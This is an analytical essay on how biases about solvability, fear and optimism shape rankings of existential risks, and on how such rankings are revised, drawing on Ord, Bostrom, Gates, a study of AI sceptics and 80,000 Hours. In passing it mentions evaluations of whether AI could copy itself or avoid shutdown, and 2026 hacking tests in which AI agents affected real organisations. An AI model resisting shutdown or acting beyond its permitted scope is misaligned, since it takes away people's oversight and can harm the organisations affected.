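The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. The reported gap between the two climate policies was 33 percentage points, but if 94 Republicans were divided equally between them, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points.

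Later evidence is mixed. The Loop's *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase* describes an exploratory analysis in which right-leaning voters worried less about the climate when policies would cost them more. But Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, surveyed 4,000 American adults and found no evidence that wishful reasoning explained why people deny that humans are responsible for climate change.

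A much larger study gives another reason to expect modest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects across party lines. The study did not isolate solution aversion, but its results make it less likely that changing the remedy in a short text usually changes belief in the problem by 33 points.

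If solution aversion affects judgements of existential risk, people who oppose regulating AI may underestimate the danger from AI. A call to stop the development of superintelligence, such as MIRI's, might then make some people more sceptical about the danger than a call for more research would. People who like a remedy might instead overestimate the problem. Forecasters can guard against both errors by estimating a risk before they discuss what to do about it.

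### Fear and efficacy

Fear of a danger can lead people to deal with it or to stop thinking about it. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain which they do. In this model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If they think they can deal with the threat, they try to control the danger; otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or denying that the threat is real.

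Witte's model therefore predicts that pessimism about solving a problem can lower someone's estimate of its probability. Anyone compiling a ranking might then mistake a low estimate for confidence that the risk will be solved by default, when it comes from a belief that nothing can be done.

Three reviews support the importance of efficacy, but they disagree about what fear does without it.

| Review | Evidence | Finding |
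|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen (2000) | About 100 studies | Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) | Six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour | A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) | 248 samples with over 27,000 people | Fear had a positive effect on average, which was stronger with a message about efficacy, and there was no sign that it backfired |

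The last two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and a frightening message may change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour. Peters and colleagues used a stricter test but had very few studies. Taken together, the reviews suggest that believing in a remedy probably helps people act on a danger, but the evidence that hopelessness leads them to deny the danger is weaker.

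Most of these studies concerned health, where a person can get a vaccine or stop smoking. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran an experiment on climate change, which is closer to existential risk. They found that dire messages reduced scepticism about climate change if they offered a solution and increased it if they did not, but only among people who strongly believed that the world is just. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues said that the original samples were too small and proposed replications with a total of 6,860 participants.

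Most people can do little about existential risk alone, which makes efficacy a particular problem. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans how much different groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 on average, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. In Witte's terms, these participants had fairly high response efficacy but low self-efficacy. Messages about extinction may therefore work better if they include something an ordinary person can do, such as contacting a politician.

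### Pseudo-inefficacy

People may also lose the motivation to help because they cannot solve the whole problem. The psychologists Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga called this "pseudoinefficacy" in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, people felt less satisfaction about helping a child when they learned about other children they could not help. The researchers called the loss of motivation "nonrational" because the help was worth just as much to the child who received it.

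An earlier experiment shows how this kind of thinking can distort priorities by leading people to value saving lives less when more people would still die. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if a disease threatened 15,000 people a year, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000.

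Someone who thinks this way about existential risks will prefer to work on small ones that they could eliminate. Suppose one programme would lower the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%, and another would eliminate a pandemic risk of 0.01%. If either catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the first programme would avert 8 million expected deaths and the second 800,000. The second may still feel more satisfying because it solves a whole problem.

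The evidence for related effects has weakened. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named girl, but $1.43 if they also saw statistics about millions of others in need. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, they found no advantage for the named victim. The replication did not test the satisfaction that Västfjäll and colleagues measured, but it is a reason to want larger studies before relying on that finding. None of these experiments concerned extinction, where there is no single identifiable person to rescue.

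### How bad people judge extinction to be

Hope can also change how bad a catastrophe seems. The clearest evidence comes from Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), who tested Parfit's comparison on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

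Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad". The next table shows how many did so in each version of the question.

| Version | Britain | United States |
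|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and have an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first disaster than between that disaster and extinction. The zebra and infertility versions suggest that they focus on the people who would die. In the American sample, however, the infertility version's increase in the share of people who saw the second difference as greater was not statistically significant.

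The very good future had the largest effect. It contained no war, crime or depression, and people were much happier than today. But this version also told participants that humanity would recover after losing 80% of its population, whereas the reminder said only that recovery was possible. Some of the increase may therefore come from confidence in recovery rather than from the quality of the future.

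A separate survey of 183 Americans avoids that problem, though it shows only a correlation. People who expected a better future if humanity survived tended to think extinction was worse (r = 0.51). So did people who were more optimistic in general (r = 0.32), but general optimism accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the answers.

A person can doubt that humanity will survive and still be optimistic about what life will be like if it does. That optimism makes extinction seem worse compared with a disaster from which people could recover. The person could therefore rank AI or engineered pandemics above nuclear war, even if they think nuclear war is more likely to kill billions.

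### Familiar dangers and good stories

People may judge a risk partly by how easily they can picture it. Bostrom suggests that films, television and novels create a "good-story bias", which makes dramatic scenarios seem more likely than dull ones. Heroes fighting off an army of robots make a better film than a disaster that kills everyone without warning, though the disaster may be far more probable. He recommends giving more weight to dull scenarios, which would change the order of the risks and might raise their total probability.

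Good-story bias could also make dangers look more solvable than they are. Heroes in films usually have time to find a solution, and the threat usually has a weakness. But Bostrom offers no experimental evidence for the bias, and the public does not always take fictional dangers seriously.

In *Existential Risks: Who knows? Who cares?*, Gaskell (2022) asked 150 people to rank Ord's 11 kinds of existential risk by importance, tractability, neglectedness and worry. The next table gives the average rank of six of these risks, where a lower number means a higher priority.

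| Risk | Importance | Worry | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 2.53 | 3.14 | 5.73 |
| Nuclear war | 3.92 | 3.57 | 5.73 |
| Natural pandemics | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.93 |
| Engineered pandemics | 5.73 | 5.47 | 6.23 |
| Asteroids and comets | 7.97 | 7.75 | 5.41 |
| Unaligned AI | 8.19 | 7.79 | 6.43 |

Participants worried most about dangers they knew from the news or their own lives. They ranked natural pandemics above engineered ones, although Ord considers engineered pandemics about 300 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. AI ranked tenth out of 11 for worry and asteroids ninth, even though both are common in films, so good-story bias alone cannot explain the order. Some people may even dismiss AI because it reminds them of science fiction.

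Worry closely followed importance (a rank correlation of 0.86) and had almost no relation to tractability (0.02). However, participants disagreed so much about which risks were solvable that the tractability averages contain little information. Every risk's average tractability rank was between 5.4 and 6.5, and if people ranked the 11 risks at random, each would average about 6. The data therefore can't show that people ignore solvability when deciding what to worry about. An individual's worry might still depend on their own view of tractability, but comparing group averages would not reveal it.

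The survey has other limits. It was an undergraduate project whose participants were mostly young, and three quarters of them were from Europe. They answered in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so AI might rank higher now. Gaskell also compared their answers with "expert" rankings that came from Ord alone.

### Direct tests of solvability and priority

Coleman and colleagues asked about solvability more directly. In a survey of 185 Americans, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Yet when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came only sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

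People evidently do not rank a risk near the top just because they believe it can be reduced. However, someone who thinks a risk can be reduced "at least slightly" may still consider it almost intractable. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a solution was possible in theory but doubted that anyone could find it.

Participants explained their priorities by how likely they thought extinction was. The median American in the first survey said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% for it to deserve the very highest priority, six times the group's median estimate of the actual risk. The researchers then ran two experiments to test whether changing such beliefs would change people's priorities.

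The first had 1,000 participants. Half of them began by considering a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. This question, which was meant to make the scale of human extinction clearer, lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. It hardly changed the priority people gave to extinction relative to five other issues.

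In the second experiment, which had 568 participants, half received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, and most of them solved the practice problems correctly. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Alternatively, the answers may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the same surveys, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority" when they considered it on its own, but it ranked sixth when they had to compare it with other issues. Surveys meant to find the public's ranking should therefore ask people to make trade-offs.

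Neither experiment tried to change what people believed about solvability. A direct test would tell one group that a particular risk will be solved by default, another that extra work could solve it, and a third that nobody can do anything about it. All three groups would then rank it against other existential risks. The existing results cast doubt on a large effect on the public's priorities, but they do not show how donors or researchers would respond.

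### Useful optimism and who joins a field

Estimates of tractability often come from people already working on the problem, who may need optimism to do that work. Overestimating a difficult project's chance of success may make it easier to start and to persist after setbacks.

In 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners often underestimate the difficulties of a project, and that this is fortunate because they would otherwise never begin. Once the difficulties appear, he thought, planners find creative ways to overcome them. When Bent Flyvbjerg tested this idea on 2,062 projects in 2016, he found that it fitted only about a fifth of them. In most cases, planners who underestimated the costs had also overestimated the benefits, so optimism also leads people to start bad projects, even if it may help them finish good ones.

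A field can become too optimistic even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose a safety programme would remove 3% of a risk, and the people studying it make honest errors. A third of them estimate 1%, a third 3% and a third 5%. The average estimate is correct, but if only those who say 5% think the work is worth doing, everyone who joins the field will overestimate its value. A donor who consults only people in the field will think the programme is two thirds more effective than it is.

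Employers may strengthen this effect if they prefer enthusiastic applicants and treat doubts about a project as a lack of ambition. Overestimates also multiply when success requires several steps. If researchers must find a good method, carry it out and persuade others to use it, someone who overestimates each chance by a factor of two will overestimate the chance of success by a factor of eight.

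Selection into a field filters out both people who expect the catastrophe to be avoided by default and people who think nothing can prevent it. Those who remain are likely to believe that the danger is great and that their work can reduce it. Using the field's own estimates may therefore place its problem too high in a ranking, even though its members seem gloomy to outsiders.

Some evidence suggests that people who work on existential risk differ from the public in their values, but it doesn't cover their beliefs about solvability. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Without any prompt about the future, 86% of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public. They may have joined the cause because they already held this view, or adopted it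 after joining.

Insiders may also have good reason to be more optimistic, because their work teaches them about promising methods that outsiders have never heard of. Donors can partly separate the effect of this knowledge from that of selection by asking people who studied a problem and then left, or who considered joining and decided against it. Researchers can keep the optimism that helps them work while using a more sober estimate to choose a problem.

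## What makes people revise a ranking

A risk's place in a ranking can change for three reasons. The world may have become safer or more dangerous, researchers may have found evidence that the risk was always smaller or larger than they thought, or the prospects of a solution may have changed. Donors should respond differently to each, but they can't tell from the new order alone which one happened.

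### Emissions and climate sensitivity

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen. One reason he gave was that many of the direst forecasts had assumed the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, but the world was now heading for somewhere between the lowest two. People's response to the threat had helped to put the world on this lower path.

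The other reason was better knowledge of climate sensitivity, roughly how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. For about 40 years, scientists had put the likely range at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a 95% chance that climate sensitivity is below 5°C.

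Ord calls the change in emissions causal, because people's actions made the world safer. The change in sensitivity is evidential, because the climate is as sensitive as before but scientists now think the worst cases are less likely. The middle of the likely range rose, however, from 3°C to 3.25°C. The new range is therefore a reason to rank climate change lower among existential risks, where the ranking depends on the extremes, but hardly a reason to rank it lower by the damage people expect from ordinary warming.

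The reason a risk estimate falls also affects what to fund next. Suppose an extra $1 billion would remove a tenth of a 1% risk, or 0.1 percentage points. If new evidence halves the estimate to 0.5%, the same money would remove only 0.05 points, and the risk should move down the list. Now suppose that past spending halved the risk instead, and worked so well that donors double their estimate of the share the next $1 billion would remove, to a fifth. A fifth of 0.5% is still 0.1 points, so further work is as valuable as before, even though the catastrophe is less likely.

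A risk that fell because people acted can also rise again if they stop. Governments could abandon their climate policies and let emissions rise again, whereas only new evidence could widen the estimated range for climate sensitivity.

### Nanotechnology's fall from first place

The largest fall in published rankings is probably that of nanotechnology. In 2002, Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct in this order, from most to least likely:

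1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which people unknowingly live
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. An accident with nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics disaster
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He gave no probabilities for the scenarios and offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He ranked nanotechnology first partly because he was pessimistic about solutions. A self-replicating robot that could destroy the biosphere seemed to him considerably easier to build than a defence against it. Governments might also struggle to control the technology because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no rare radioactive isotopes or large factories. Even if a defence came in time, rival states might race to build nanotechnology weapons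 and have strong reasons to strike first.

Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported estimates from participants at a conference in Oxford. The table gives their median estimate of the chance of each disaster before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
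| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons still ranked first for extinction, but AI was now tied with them, and nuclear war had fallen below engineered pandemics. The median estimates for AI were the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, so participants seem to have expected that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

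Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians for speculative dangers could be too high. The long period the results cover also affects the ranking. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom put nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemics high among near- to medium-term catastrophes, and mentioned nanotechnology among technologies people might develop.

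By 2020, nanotechnology was no longer among the main risks that Ord estimated separately. The main results of the 2022 forecasting tournament do not include a figure for it either.

A safer design can change how people rank a risk. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the fear of runaway replicators, or "gray goo", in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix revised that scenario in the paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*, arguing that nanotechnology would not need robots that roam freely and copy themselves. They thought machines fixed inside a factory, using materials that people supply, would be more practical. A runaway replicator would then have to come from a difficult and deliberate project rather than an accident. They considered new weapons a more serious danger.

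This revision can't explain the whole fall. It mainly concerns accidents, which Bostrom had already ranked only sixth. It also came four years before the Oxford conference, where participants still ranked nanotechnology weapons joint first.

The weapons probably fell in the ranking because nobody has built the technology, a general-purpose machine that assembles objects atom by atom. Most research went into new materials and electronics instead. But slow progress so far is weak evidence about the rest of the century. Suppose someone in 2008 gave a 50% chance that the technology would arrive by 2100, with each year equally likely. After 18 years without it, they should lower that chance only to about 45%. People who had expected it soon, or who have since learned that it is harder than they thought, should lower their estimates much more.

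Changes in attention and classification may account for some of the rest. As AI advanced, researchers had a more immediate danger to study, though a risk doesn't become smaller because people stop studying it. Some of the risk from nanotechnology also moved into the entry for AI, since a hostile superintelligence might design such weapons itself. In 2002, Bostrom left open which technology would come first. If AI does, a separate entry for nanotechnology could count some of the same catastrophes twice.

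### Ord's 2024 reassessment

In his 2024 talk, Ord gave the direction of each change in his estimates but no new probabilities. He had rounded his earlier figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that none had moved very far.

| Risk | Estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Lower emissions, and less chance of extreme sensitivity |
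| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | The war in Ukraine, a likely arms race and less money for prevention |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | Better technology, but weak institutions and risky research |
| AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | Language models, fiercer competition and better governance |

The order hardly changed. Climate change and nuclear war had been tied, and nuclear war now ranked third. To rank as high as pandemics, nuclear war would have had to become about 33 times as likely.

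Ord had kept his estimate for nuclear war low partly because nobody knew of a way that a war with current arsenals could cause extinction. He now expected arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, after decades of decline, which would weaken that reason. He also thought that people working on nuclear risk might keep the rise mild rather than dramatic. Their work could therefore become more valuable even as the outlook got worse.

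The technical prospects for a solution to pandemics had improved. Covid-19 vaccines had arrived at least a year sooner than experts expected. Ord was also excited about genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens, better ventilation, and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

Political prospects had worsened. Ord had expected a clear danger to unite people, but during the pandemic the unity lasted only a few months. Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next one. Scientists continued research that made some pathogens more dangerous, and language models could help more people make biological weapons.

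Ord's verdict on AI depended partly on a change in the technology. Around 2019, the leading systems were agents trained to beat opponents in games. By 2024, they were language models, which had learned a lot about human values from text and were not inherently agents. The scenario in *The Precipice*, in which an AI agent with the wrong goals outmanoeuvres humanity, therefore didn't directly apply. Ord hoped that developers might build safe AI that was not an agent and use it to help make agents safe, or that governments might outlaw advanced agents. He also suggested that models trained on human writing might level off near human ability.

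### What has changed since 2024

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as Ord had expected. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September.

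The prospects for a new treaty are unclear. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) describes Chinese resistance to President Trump's proposal for a three-way agreement. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three countries' leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a statement is easy to make and doesn't limit any weapons. But the end of New START doesn't itself add weapons, so whether arsenals grow in the way that worried Ord depends on what the three governments do next.

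Ord's premise about agents is now much weaker. He recognised that people could turn language models into agents, and developers have since done so. In the 2026 hacking tests, for example, Claude models worked through computer networks on their own and sometimes affected real organisations. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, the method behind the game-playing systems that Ord worried about. Companies could still build advanced AI that is not an agent, but they did not wait for it before building agents, and governments have not outlawed agents.

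His suggestion that language models might level off near human ability also looks much weaker, because AI helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, which the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified as correct. One governance improvement he counted was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. His point that language models know a lot about human values still holds, but he thought the remaining difficulty was making them care.

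In a 2025 essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argued that a model gets far less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from predicting text. His argument is about the speed of AI progress and does not include a new estimate of the risk.

### Gates on climate and innovation

Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of global health, reconsidered his climate priorities as he became more confident in technology. In *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo for that year's UN climate summit, Gates (2025) wrote that climate change is serious but will not end humanity. He thought too much concern with near-term emissions goals was diverting money from better ways to help people in poor countries.

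When Gates started Breakthrough Energy, a clean-energy investment platform, in 2015, he wasn't sure affordable zero-carbon technologies would be ready for wide use in time. Ten years later, he was confident they would be ready within a decade, given the right policies and investment. He pointed to the International Energy Agency's forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040, which had fallen from 50 billion tons a year to 30 billion.

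Because he expected innovation to prevent the worst outcomes, he gave less priority to near-term emissions goals. But he also believed that more funding leads to more innovation, so he planned to invest more of his own money in clean energy.

In the memo, Gates based his ranking on what the next dollar would achieve as well as on optimism about clean energy. He calculated that Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, saves a life for a little more than $1,000. Health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million people a year, compared with about 500,000 deaths from extreme heat. These figures could justify spending aid on vaccines even if he were pessimistic about clean energy. He told reporters that he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming to eradicate malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025).

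Climate scientists disputed Gates's framing more than his claim about survival. In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), Katharine Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper predict human extinction from climate change in the next couple of centuries, and called the idea a straw man. She also objected to treating climate change as one more bucket alongside other problems, and compared it to a hole in every bucket because it makes poverty, hunger and disease worse. Hulme (2025), in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, sided with Gates, describing climate change as a real but relative risk.

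Hayhoe's comparison of climate change to a hole in a bucket is a good reason to include indirect harm when estimating how bad climate change is. It doesn't establish where the next dollar should go, since for some problems it may be cheaper to keep addressing them directly than to limit climate change.

In *On the Gates climate memo*, Hausfather (2025) agreed that projected warming by 2100 had fallen from about 3.5°C to about 2.7°C. But even if we knew future emissions exactly, warming could still reach 3.7°C or more, because we don't know exactly how the climate and carbon cycle will respond. He therefore sees emissions cuts as insurance against the worst cases. Lower expected warming is a reason to cut emissions less only if the worst cases have also become less likely or less harmful.

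Hausfather also doubted that spending less on emissions would free money for health. The world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, mostly within middle- and high-income countries, which would probably spend any savings on other domestic priorities. This objection applies less to foreign aid, Gates's main concern. In the poorest countries, Hausfather too wants to give less priority to cutting emissions and more to adaptation and development.

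Confidence in innovation can be mistaken too. Mann (2025) argues in *Michael Mann to Bill Gates* that Gates sees a technological fix for every problem because technology is his only tool. Hausfather points out that innovation has also made oil and gas cheaper, and that government support did much to make solar power so cheap. If governments assumed emissions would fall anyway and withdrew that support, they could undo the progress that made them optimistic. Gates urged governments to keep funding clean technology, but Hausfather notes that Trump and others on the right presented Gates's memo as proof that climate change was a hoax.

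### A study of AI sceptics and the concerned

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion held by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about the risk by 2100.

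Existential catastrophe in this study meant extinction, or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that surpasses people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
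| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of effort. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

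One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, avoid shutdown or do similarly dangerous things. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A person can expect new evidence to change their risk estimate substantially, even if they expect no change on average. In one illustration from the study, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must still average 25%, because anyone who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried.

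The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about alignment and alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, whereas the concerned group thought of the species humans had driven to extinction.

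Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three lowered their estimates because they thought a solution had become more likely, not because the sceptics' arguments had persuaded them.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond. But scholars with opposing views often change their minds only a little when they work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated answers.

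### How to revise a ranking well

Anyone who revises a ranking should say which estimate has changed and by how much. "Nuclear risk is up" could mean that war is more likely, that a war would kill more people, or that prevention has become harder. The first two would raise nuclear war's priority, while the third could lower it. Bostrom's 2002 list gives only an order, so nobody can tell how much less worrying nanotechnology has become since then.

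People revising a ranking should also avoid counting the same news twice. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave New START a 90% chance of expiring, and put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.11% if it expired and 0.05% if it didn't. Their overall estimate was 0.104%. When the treaty expired, they should have raised it only to 0.11%, because they had already allowed for most of the bad news. Someone who had been sure the treaty would survive should have more than doubled their estimate, from 0.05% to 0.11%.

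A lesson from one risk may apply to others. If Covid-19 showed that people unite against a common danger for only a few months, that is a reason for pessimism about any catastrophe that requires long cooperation, including one caused by AI. Someone who applied the lesson only to pandemics would rank them higher for a reason that several risks share.

Forecasters benefit from deciding in advance what evidence would justify a change. A forecaster who commits to doubling their estimate for nuclear war if arsenals grow by half, for example, would find it harder to explain away unwelcome news or to follow their peers. Following peers is a real risk, since both groups in the AI study thought that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would be highly informative. Those peers may have learned something new, but if everyone watches everyone else, a small piece of evidence could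 move them all too far.

Small revisions can also change a ranking. If Ord's estimate for AI fell by half, from 10% to 5%, and his estimate for engineered pandemics rose by half, from 1 in 30 to 1 in 20, the two risks would be equal. Both changes are smaller than the threefold error he allows for in each figure.

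## How organisations arrive at one list, and objections to having one

When two risks are this close, whoever compiles a list has to decide which goes first, and readers rarely learn how. 80,000 Hours has explained its choices more fully than most organisations. Over ten years it has changed both its method and the order of its list.

### Scores on a logarithmic scale

In 2016, 80,000 Hours used numerical scores to compare ten problems. The organisation's early career guide, *80,000 Hours* (Todd, 2017), profiles ten: AI, biosecurity, nuclear security, extreme climate change, factory farming, health in poor countries, smoking in the developing world, land use reform, research on global priorities, and promoting effective altruism. The organisation was therefore comparing existential risks with problems that do not threaten humanity's survival.

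Staff at 80,000 Hours scored each problem for scale, neglectedness and solvability, then added the three scores. Two extra points on any score represented a tenfold increase in that factor, so adding the scores was equivalent to multiplying the factors. Solvability was at first a qualitative judgement. In February 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the percentage of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it.

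| Share of the problem solved by doubling the effort | Solvability score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0 |

A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certain progress on a tenth of it.

In the organisation's profile of AI, by Robert Wiblin, AI scored 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, a total of 27. It ranked first even though staff expected that doubling the effort would remove only about 1% of the problem. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, the scores made AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, which ranked last.

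Taken literally, a score of 27 means that one more person working on AI would lower existential risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. If an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that would save about 25,000 lives in expectation. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on such figures and did not believe that problems differed as much as the scores implied. It was reasonably confident in a comparison only if the totals were at least four points apart, which is a hundredfold difference. By that standard, the scores could distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not most problems from those ranked next to them.

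### Editorial judgement

80,000 Hours later dropped the numbers. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained in an online discussion that the staff's views had not really been based on the calculations, which had also suggested misleading precision. Koehler instead surveyed staff and outside advisers about their personal rankings and decided how to combine them, without a vote. The process started from the previous list, and Koehler acknowledged that one person's views could have an outsized influence on the result.

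Dropping the numbers reduced false precision but made the list harder to check. In *seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why AI ranked so far above factory farming when their summaries looked alike. 80,000 Hours had described AI as having a "very large" impact and being somewhat neglected, and factory farming as having a "large" impact and being moderately neglected. It had called both moderately tractable. 80,000 Hours replied that the order was partly an overall judgement, but that it considered AI 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, a difference readers could not have inferred from the word "very".

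One participant in the discussion with Koehler suggested combining the advisers' rankings with a formula, as forecasters often do. This would at least show how much the final editor had changed the order. 80,000 Hours does not publish its surveys, but publishing them would show much the same thing.

### The demotion of climate change

In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category, placing it near global health, and moved factory farming into the top category. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* gives the reasons, which include two kinds of optimism that had opposite effects on the rankings.

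The organisation expected progress on climate change to continue, because cheaper clean technology and stronger policies had already lowered projections of warming. It also put the direct risk of extinction from climate change below one in a million. Both beliefs lowered its estimate of the problem's scale.

80,000 Hours thought climate change was probably more tractable than at least some of its top problems. People can measure success by counting emissions, and several policies have a good record. German subsidies, for example, helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. But the organisation judged that differences in scale and neglectedness outweighed this advantage in tractability.

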